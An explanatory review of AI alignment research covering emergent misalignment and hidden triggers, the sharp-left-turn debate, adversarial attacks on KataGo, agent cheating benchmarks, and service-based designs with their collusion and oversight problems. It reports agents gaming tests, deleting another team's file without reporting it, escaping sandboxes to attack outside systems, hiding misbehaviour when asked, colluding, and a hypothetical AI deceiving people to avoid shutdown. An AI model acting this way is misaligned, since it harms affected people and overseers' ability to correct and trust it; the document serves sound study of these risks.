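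### Fixes that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then found that training it on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the resulting misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to confirm in *An Emergent Mirage* that such misalignment is easy to reverse. They trained one model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Forty examples of good advice reversed the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice didn't bring it back.

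But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. A fix for misalignment may therefore depend on a superficial feature of the training examples, such as their length. The finding doesn't refute the earlier result, which used a different model and different data.

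An apparent fix may also hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to put the answer into a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture.

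In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Code-like prompts could also bring out misalignment in models trained on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones. The same was true of models trained on the teaching version of the insecure-code data, which had looked harmless in the original study. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on general questions could easily miss all of these problems.

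Anthropic uses a different method, called inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. In MacDiarmid's experiments, the model still cheated, but much less misalignment followed, while strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. The likely reason, as with the teaching data, is that cheating with permission is not an example of dishonesty. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit in their own setting, but note that another replication found none.

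They also tried to give the model this permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model's answers then favoured cheating, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's answers about a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will change the model.

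Inoculation prompting can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the inoculation prompt could bring out misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

### Good behaviour can spread too

If the effects of narrow training spread because models generalise, training on good behaviour in one field should improve behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models with equal computation, using the same data for 95% of the training. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard data, while the other was rewarded for beneficial behaviour in conversations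 about health.

The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and significantly worse on one. It scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the other model, and it was less deceptive in its written reasoning. Its improvement on a test of general misalignment was too small to distinguish from chance.

This training covered a narrow subject, but it rewarded traits that are useful in almost any field, including honesty, caution about risk and openness to correction. Rewarding a model only for naming the right drug might not have had the same effect. For a developer who wants a specialised system, what to reward may therefore matter as much as which field to train in.

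The researchers also trained a model on beneficial behaviour in many fields, then fine-tuned it on inaccurate and unsafe medical answers. It scored better on alignment tests than a comparison model that had the same harmful training. The earlier training reduced the spread of harmful behaviour but did not prevent it, and the researchers say they have not yet isolated the cause.

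## Do safeguards fitted to today's systems hold for stronger ones?

Developers test safeguards on current models, then use similar safeguards on later, more capable ones. Taylor (2016) proposed that a safeguard is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system doesn't know a fact it could discover or can't come up with a particular strategy. A monitor would not meet this standard if it works only because the model hasn't noticed it. The quantilizer's ceiling on harm does meet it, because the ceiling holds however well the system ranks its actions.

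### What the user wants from one task

Many safeguards aim only to make a system do what its user wants in the task at hand. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano calls this narrow value learning. The system learns, for example, that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. It may correct errors that the user would recognise, but it doesn't pursue very different short-term goals, even if it concludes that they would serve the user better in the long run.

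Ambitious value learning means learning everything the user wants, including outcomes in the distant future. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, a system that had learned this could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Christiano considers this much harder than narrow value learning. People are uncertain and inconsistent about how to balance their own welfare with that of others, and the system would also have to answer unfamiliar questions, such as which kinds of creature matter. He thinks it is unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

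A task-specific alignment solution achieves the narrow aim for some range of tasks. Christiano's main doubt about such methods is that a clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and people will want to use them, but judging those plans seems to require knowing what is good overall. Still, he thinks the narrow approach can handle more than it first appears to. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, and a system could learn this the same way it learns that someone wants to make an appointment. It could also help people deliberate without knowing what they should conclude.

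This defence relies on continued feedback. Christiano's system keeps collecting data and asking its users questions as conditions change, so it never has to generalise very far in one step. The defence is weaker if abilities grow too suddenly for the feedback to keep up.

### Why abilities might outrun alignment

In 2022, Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's abilities will at some point grow suddenly, and that its alignment will not grow with them. He calls this change a "sharp left turn". He expects some AI to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without specific training in its most impressive skills. His precedent is human evolution, since people reached the moon even though natural selection never favoured good rocket engineers. The change does not require an AI that redesigns itself, he argues,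 because humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Soares expects abilities to spread this way because they share a common core. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different tasks, just as the same laws of arithmetic apply whatever people are counting. Training can therefore lead to good general reasoning from many different starting points.

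No comparable pressure moves a system's goals towards the intended ones. Good reasoning helps with almost any goal, so improving a system's reasoning doesn't ensure that it will pursue the intended one. Natural selection gave our ape ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these drives helped them pass on their genes. Humans now understand genetics, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they often use condoms to avoid reproducing.

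New abilities also give an AI options that its training never covered. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. It also learns to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects, and it answers moral questions well. In his scenario, the training that made the AI's beliefs accurate still works after the sharp left turn, but the training to accept shutdown fails. The AI now understands that staying on would help it achieve its goals, and it can deceive people to avoid being shut down.

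The conclusion depends on each of these claims. If a system had to learn every field separately, its abilities would not improve sharply in all of them. If training shaped goals as reliably as beliefs, the system would keep the right goals after its abilities improved. If it learned a general principle of accepting correction from the video games, that principle might also cover the new options.

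The argument concerns systems whose abilities span many fields. A protein-structure predictor gains no new way to resist shutdown as it becomes more accurate. A specialised assistant built on a general language model carries more risk, because its developer can replace the underlying model with a stronger one and keep the old safeguards.

Soares would call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a standard well short of proof. But he expects models to keep improving on tests of alignment before the sharp left turn, and he thinks this will give people false confidence. He could change his mind if we understood intelligence better technically, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without the turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance. He acknowledges that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it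 is too late.

### Is evolution a good guide?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, points out that natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Language models first learn from human text, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to shape their behaviour. This makes those concepts more likely to become part of the models' motivation, though a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Soares also grants that people who can foresee problems and adjust the training have a better chance than natural selection did.

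Carlsmith also argues that if pessimists count a chatbot's strange behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is difficult, they should count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. Soares could reply that none of these situations is new enough, because the system still lacks the abilities that would make resisting people worthwhile. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a weaker system's behaviour is evidence about a much stronger one at all.

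A later review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. This helps explain why both sides can seem right. A system that learns by itself finds out that its beliefs are wrong when its predictions fail, but it gets no such signal when its goals drift. People who keep supervising it can correct both. The review's conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

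Carlsmith also replies that alignment can tolerate more error than Soares allows. He accepts that slightly wrong values could lead to disaster if a very powerful system pursued them as hard as possible over the long term, but he argues that developers don't have to build such a system. They need one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Its reasons for refusing can be strange, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

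Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. A system with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, or it might pretend to be aligned during training. Its refusals also have to work the first time it gets a real chance to take over. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals in systems smarter than people, and he wants any period of dependence to be short.

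### Safeguards that last one generation

A safeguard need not last forever if people can replace it in time. Carlsmith hopes that moderately capable systems will follow instructions well enough to do a lot of alignment research, which would help people make the next generation safe. Shah expected AI to improve gradually and had similar hopes for human review of plans and other partial fixes. He also thought a system's planning had a fair chance of being aimed at a good enough goal without much effort.

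Yudkowsky thought such hopes survived only because people described the helpful system too vaguely. In his published discussion with Shah, he suggested that optimists imagine the system supplying complete recipes for molecular factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. This is a fair criticism of any plan that never specifies what work the system will do. It has less force against a plan that names the work and shows how people would check it, as with a machine-readable proof.

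Gradual growth helps only if the risk at each step falls fast enough. Suppose that AI reaches some high level of ability in 20 steps, and that each step has an independent 2% chance of a failure that nobody notices in time. The total risk is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

Dividing the same growth into 40 steps with a 1% risk each also gives a total risk of about 33%. If the smaller steps let people find and fix enough problems to cut the risk per step to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 18%. The case for gradual progress therefore depends on people learning from mistakes between steps, and it fails if the stronger systems' mistakes are new in kind or impossible to see.

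### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Researchers can use the board game Go to test whether greater ability makes a system more reliable. The best programs are far stronger than any human, there are few legal moves to defend against, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an attacking program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit that opponent rather than to play well.

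Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%.

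The new attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Yet amateurs could easily counter the attacker's tricks and beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, though people had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019.

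The developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its strength with further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models.

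| Program attacked | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Circular group | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on circular positions | Circular group | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Tricking KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
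| KataGo, May 2024, trained on later attacks too | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular group | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular group, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not all comparable, because the programs examined different numbers of positions. The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. But every defence failed against some newly trained attacker, and most successful attacks were variations on the trick the defenders already knew. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks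 might eventually work. *GPT-Red* (2026) gives this idea some support for language models, since training an attacker and a defender together steadily improved the defender's resistance to attacks kept out of training. But resisting those attacks is easier than resisting a new attacker trained against the finished defender, which is the test the Go defences failed.

The KataGo result shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still unreliable, even in one narrow field. It isn't an example of Soares's sharp left turn, because KataGo did not acquire a wrong goal. But it does limit Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers. A rare mistake may be acceptable when situations arise by chance, but an opponent that searches for the mistake can make it happen in almost every game. An AI that checks a stronger agent's work could be vulnerable in the same way if the agent has a reason to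 look for the checker's blind spots.

### Cheating by general agents

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often general agents misbehave when no one is attacking them. It gives the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

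| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable 5.2, two of the most capable public models, are near the top of this table, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company, as we would expect if developers were successfully updating their safeguards. But the estimates are rough, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

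In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend with ability in how often models tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate seemed to depend substantially on how developers had trained the model. A Chinese report on the results, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%. When asked, the models often failed to admit what they had done.

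Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. A safeguard that works on one agent may therefore fail in a team, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

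Gray Swan's rates don't show whether the problem is shrinking, because they cover only models that companies have released. If companies hold back the models that behave worst, the released ones will look well behaved even if the problem is growing. AISI warns that stronger models may also find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. Tests could then miss more of the cheating.

Danger can grow even as the rate of cheating falls, because total harm also depends on how many tasks agents perform and how much damage each cheat does. If the rate fell from 10% to 1% while the average damage rose a hundredfold, the expected harm per task would be ten times higher. In a serious case reported by AISI, the institute accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed because those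 systems were well secured. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Gray Swan's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of other differences between models, including their developers' safety training. Researchers could isolate it by training a series of increasingly capable models with the same safeguards, then training new attackers against each one, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. If successful attacks took steadily more effort, that would be good evidence that the safeguards improve with ability. Soares would still doubt that the pattern would continue past the sharp left turn, but if protection declined steadily, developers would know they had a problem well before then.

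## Can many narrow services replace one general agent?

AI would be easier to safeguard if developers divided the work among many systems, each with a limited job, instead of building a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services and argued that such systems could together do anything a general agent could.

### Services that build services

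In Drexler's sense, a service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. No single service has to be general. The collection becomes general if one of its services develops new services, because it can then add services for tasks the existing ones don't cover.

Drexler uses the same reasoning to argue that AI can improve AI without a self-improving agent. AI research consists of tasks that people perform, such as designing training algorithms and testing the results. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too, and better tools will then help to produce better tools without any of them rewriting itself. For example, developers can pool the experience of a thousand self-driving cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out, while each car's software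 stays fixed between updates. Drexler therefore regards general agents as possible products of AI research, but not as necessary for carrying it out.

Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. A translator takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. Translating very well might require deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, so a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. He argues that this would not make the translator dangerous, because training for quality and efficiency would direct all the knowledge to the text being translated.

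Part of this argument has not held up well. Drexler expected that making AI systems more efficient would remove abilities their tasks didn't need. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. As he later noted, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model, a month after his report. GPT-2's successors translate, write code and plan journeys.

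Drexler accepted that some services are agents, including self-driving cars, and thought people would probably build general agents too unless somebody actively prevented it. But he argued that very capable services would, or easily could, come first. People could then use them to study and contain the agents, and would have little practical need for self-modifying agents of their own. He also warned that services could help malicious users, manipulate the public, or combine into something that behaves like an agent, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

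### A vaccine from separate services

Drexler describes engineering design and biomedical research as chains of distinct tasks. Suppose a health agency used such a chain to develop a vaccine against a new virus.

| Service | Task | What people decide | Competence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Summarise research on the virus and its relatives | Which viral protein to target | Broad within biology |
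| Specification | Turn the agency's wishes into measurable requirements | Whether the requirements are right | Broad, including what patients will accept |
| Design | Propose 1,000 molecules and pass on the 20 that do best in simulation | Nothing at this step | Narrow |
| Criticism | Look for toxicity, weak protection and possible misuse | Which five molecules to make | Broad, because nobody can list every fault in advance |
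| Testing | Run fixed laboratory experiments on the five | Whether to begin human trials | Narrow for each experiment |
| Coordination | Order the work, settle conflicts and commission missing services | The budget and the stopping point | Broadest of all |

Several of these limits would make the project safer. The design service needs no access to the internet or to the scientists who review its work. As Drexler suggests, developers can also score it on how well a molecule would work if somebody used it, so manipulating its clients would not raise its score. Human review adds less of a burden here than it might elsewhere, since ethics boards and regulators already require it.

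The table also shows a limit to dividing work among narrow services. A protein designer can be narrow, at least in a field with good data, but the coordinator can't, because it has to work out why an experiment failed and what to try next. If it also chooses which results the scientists see, their decisions depend on its selection.

### Are the parts too weak or too strong?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo agreed that separate services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His objections centered on the coordinator. If trained to combine services for any task, it would need superhuman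 planning, wide knowledge and long periods to carry out its plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

Critics close to MIRI similarly objected that Drexler had not divided the work finely enough. Soares told him that the separate systems would either lack what makes intelligence useful or include one with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

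Ngo gave several reasons to doubt that a finer division would work. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that between a service for understanding and a service for writing. Many tasks also use the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to build those abilities once. And systems that learn their own internal structure often outperform systems whose structure people designed. Ngo remarked that one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, but a division that people cannot understand offers little protection.

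Drexler replies that human organisations achieve things no individual could by dividing the work among specialists, and that merging the daily work of organic chemists and customer-relations staff would bring little benefit. He also cites a Google translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected a few of them for each piece of text. During training, the experts came to specialise in odd features of grammar and meaning that nobody had chosen. This is evidence that dividing labour is efficient, but it also supports Ngo's point, because the most efficient division of a task may not be one that a supervisor can follow.

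Since then, developers have mostly built broad models. In a discussion titled *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one participant observed that the field could have developed modular services but had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". Another agreed that the instances of ChatGPT all being copies of the same system counts against Drexler's picture, but did not accept that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

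### From services to roles

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) adapts the proposal to language models. In this arrangement, some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Goals come in as prompts, and most proposals are thrown away. A plan has to be written out so that the next system can use it, and reviewers can reject one that is badly explained.

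Drexler says that very capable general models could fill all of these roles. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence," he writes. He concedes the critics' point that some parts may be as capable as a general agent. So the protection has to come from the separation between roles, however capable each model is.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, gives a reason to expect the separation to hold. He argues that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or role. He attributes this to the way developers select systems, which differs greatly from natural selection. If he is right, a model that proposes a plan has no lasting interest in whether people adopt it. But training can leave a model with unintended aims, and assigning it a role in a prompt does not remove them.

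For that case, Drexler relies on making collusion difficult. His 2019 report says that untrustworthy systems can cooperate against their users more easily when they are few and similar, meet repeatedly, and can see what the others do. Developers can reverse each condition. They can erase each system's memory after every question, tell it little about its circumstances, and use many different critics, any one of which could expose a bad answer. Critics had argued that adding more AI systems would not help if they all wanted to cooperate. Drexler answered in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that developers can deliberately make AI systems different from each other.

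The value of extra critics depends on how different they are. If ten critics each miss a harmful plan 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in 10 billion cases. If they are copies of one model with a blind spot covering 1% of harmful plans, at least 1% of harmful plans will get past all ten, and adding a thousand more copies would not lower that minimum. Drexler argued for the benefits of diversity but did not test how much of it developers can achieve, and today's reliance on a few foundation models makes diversity harder to achieve.

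### Prices that nobody agreed on

Economists have studied a simple case in which separate systems end up cooperating at other people's expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that let Q-learning algorithms set their prices. In each round, both algorithms chose from 15 possible prices. They could remember the prices from the previous round, but they couldn't communicate, and each learned only from its own firm's profits. The researchers measured the outcome as

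Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This is 0% if the firms compete fully and 100% if they price like a single monopolist. It averaged 85% across 1,000 runs of a representative experiment.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other. The other cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a cartel do, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Inspecting either program alone would have shown only an algorithm designed to make a profit for its owner.

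The simulation has almost exactly the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion, since its two similar players meet repeatedly and see each other's prices. His remedy of using more players helped only partly, with the measure falling to 64% for three firms and 56% for four. Erasing memory should help more, because an algorithm that cannot remember a price cut cannot punish it.

The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, far more than most markets would allow. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that prices in such simulations may stay high without any sophisticated strategy, because the algorithms explore too few alternatives.

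Evidence from a real market supports the result. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. Language models may also learn much faster than Q-learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over a few hundred rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level, although GPT-4 was told only to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high prices went.

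### When a scaffold supplies the persistence

The pricing algorithms each had a goal, but together they produced a result that neither was built to seek. A scaffold, by contrast, can turn a series of short answers into the steady pursuit of one goal.

*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, is a clear example from the video game Minecraft. It used GPT-4 without changing the model's weights, with separate sets of prompts for proposing the next task, writing a program for it, and judging whether the program had worked. These roles are close to Drexler's proposers, implementers and critics. Each call to the model ended with a short piece of text, and ordinary software stored successful programs for later use. The combined system explored the game for long periods, discovering 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier scaffolds.

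The researchers then changed one part at a time. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. Much of the system's persistence therefore came from how the parts were connected. GPT-4 had already had training beyond text prediction, so these results do not show what a pure predictor would do in the same scaffold. The overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible, was also written in the prompt, where anybody could read or change it.

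A composite may also have aims that nobody wrote down. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argued that even if every system in it were mostly aligned, the whole would be under pressure to obtain a larger budget. For instance, if managers keep the combinations of services that deliver the most, and those with more computing power deliver more, they will gradually select combinations that request more of it. Another commenter replied that there is also strong pressure towards honesty, because logs record every disagreement between systems, and people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. That pressure works against deception that the logs reveal, but it does less to prevent a slow drift towards larger budgets, which can happen even if every system is honest.

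Drexler accepts that a world of AI services would tend to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its technology, as the global economy already does. He compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. The difference matters for predicting behaviour because an economy doesn't secretly plan to stop people from regulating it, although it can still be very hard to stop.

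### A safety argument for the whole

Aguirre also favours combining components, but on stricter terms. *Keep the Future Human* allows some parts to be black boxes, provided that none comes close to general human-level AI. Only the composite would be both very general and very capable. People would make the key decisions, and guarantees would limit what the system did by itself. Drexler permits much stronger parts and relies on the relations between them for safety. Aguirre's version is therefore safer against a single treacherous component, but more exposed to the objection that a system built from weak parts will itself be weak. Both versions require someone to show that the combination is safe, which evidence about each part can't do alone.

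Limiting how long each service runs does not limit how long the whole system runs. If every service stops after an hour, a coordinator that calls 1,000 of them in turn can still run a project for about six weeks, carrying information from each call to the next. Limits on time, money and memory therefore have to apply to the whole chain, and something outside the coordinator has to enforce them.

Messages between services need limits too. Ordinary-looking text can carry hidden signals, as in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. A restricted format, such as a form with fixed numerical fields, leaves less room for them, though it also carries less useful information.

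The argument must also cover failures that several parts share. Developers could measure these by planting the same faults in many proposals and recording how often all the critics miss the same one, instead of reporting each critic's average. Testing whole teams would show whether agents behave differently around each other, as Vaid's agents did when they cheated far more after seeing a teammate get away with cheating.

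Finally, the collection changes when a service adds new services, which creates interactions that no earlier test covered. A hundred services already have 4,950 possible pairings and many more larger combinations, so nobody can test them all. A convincing argument would have to rest on rules that every new service must obey, such as a fixed list of permitted connections and a total budget that no service can raise. Aguirre hopes that AI will eventually help to prove such properties mathematically, first for the ordinary software that surrounds the models. That software is the easiest part to verify, and in a composite it also determines which models can act and on whose instructions.

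## Will people keep tools as tools?

A restriction protects people only while somebody keeps it in place. Anyone who controls a scaffold can turn a tool into an agent, so whether tools remain tools depends largely on whether people want to make that change. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will. Gwern argues that agents are worth more because they don't wait for people, and that they become more capable because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

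### The price of waiting for a person

Customers usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it. Gwern points out that a driver who asks for directions would rather be driven there, and an investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip about which share to buy for the next few microseconds.

People also slow a process down, and this matters more as AI gets faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a person takes five minutes to check each piece of AI work.

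| Time the AI takes | Share of total time spent on checking | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8% | 1.1 times |
| 6 minutes | 45% | 1.8 times |
| 36 seconds | 89% | 9.3 times |

As an AI system gets faster, waiting for a person to check its work takes up a larger share of the total time. Checking also takes up a larger share of the total cost as computing gets cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that on current trends the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 to run today would cost about 10 cents in five years, while the person checking it would still cost the same.

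Eventually, human checking may stop helping. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and people picked among them. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. Chess favors this argument because the program already has the right goal. Someone reviewing an agent's plan for a company or a patient may still notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, even if the reviewer is slower and less skilled.

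Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the worry that many copies of an agent might fail together could slow the adoption of agents or keep them out of some fields, but the pressure to use them would remain.

### Choosing what to learn from

An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can and sometimes more. Gwern calls this a trivial proof, and it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The more interesting claim is that a system learns better when it can choose its actions, even if people only want answers from it.

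Suppose a learner has to locate a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 by testing whether points lie above or below it. To find the cut-off to within a thousandth, it needs about a thousand tests if the points are picked at random, but about ten if it chooses each point to halve the remaining range. Gwern collects examples of similar choices at every level of machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that no human game contained.

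Gwern uses "action" very broadly here. It includes a network's choice of which part of a protein sequence to concentrate on, which happens entirely inside the calculation and affects nobody. Picking examples from a fixed dataset is nearly as harmless. Running a laboratory experiment affects the world, and testing different answers on millions of users affects it more. So the argument shows that strong systems need to make many internal choices, which they can do while remaining tools in Karnofsky's sense. LawZero's plan to keep the effects of published answers out of training gives up only the choices that affect the world most, although some of those may be valuable.

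For several years, the evidence was against the claim in Gwern's essay that a tool AI can only give its best guess from a static dataset and "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". The leading language models of 2020 to 2023 got most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and they became much more capable than the essay would suggest.

More recent systems fit the argument better. Genewein and colleagues describe models that improve their answers by spending more computation on a question, though the gains level off fairly quickly. They also think AI is plausibly already helping to create better training data for its successors, but say it has only just begun to automate AI research. If AI systems come to choose the experiments that shape later systems, that will support Gwern, but it will also fit Drexler's picture of automated research without a self-improving agent.

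### From text predictors to agents

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It was trained only to predict text, but Gwern was struck by how well it could imitate agents. ChatGPT followed in late 2022.

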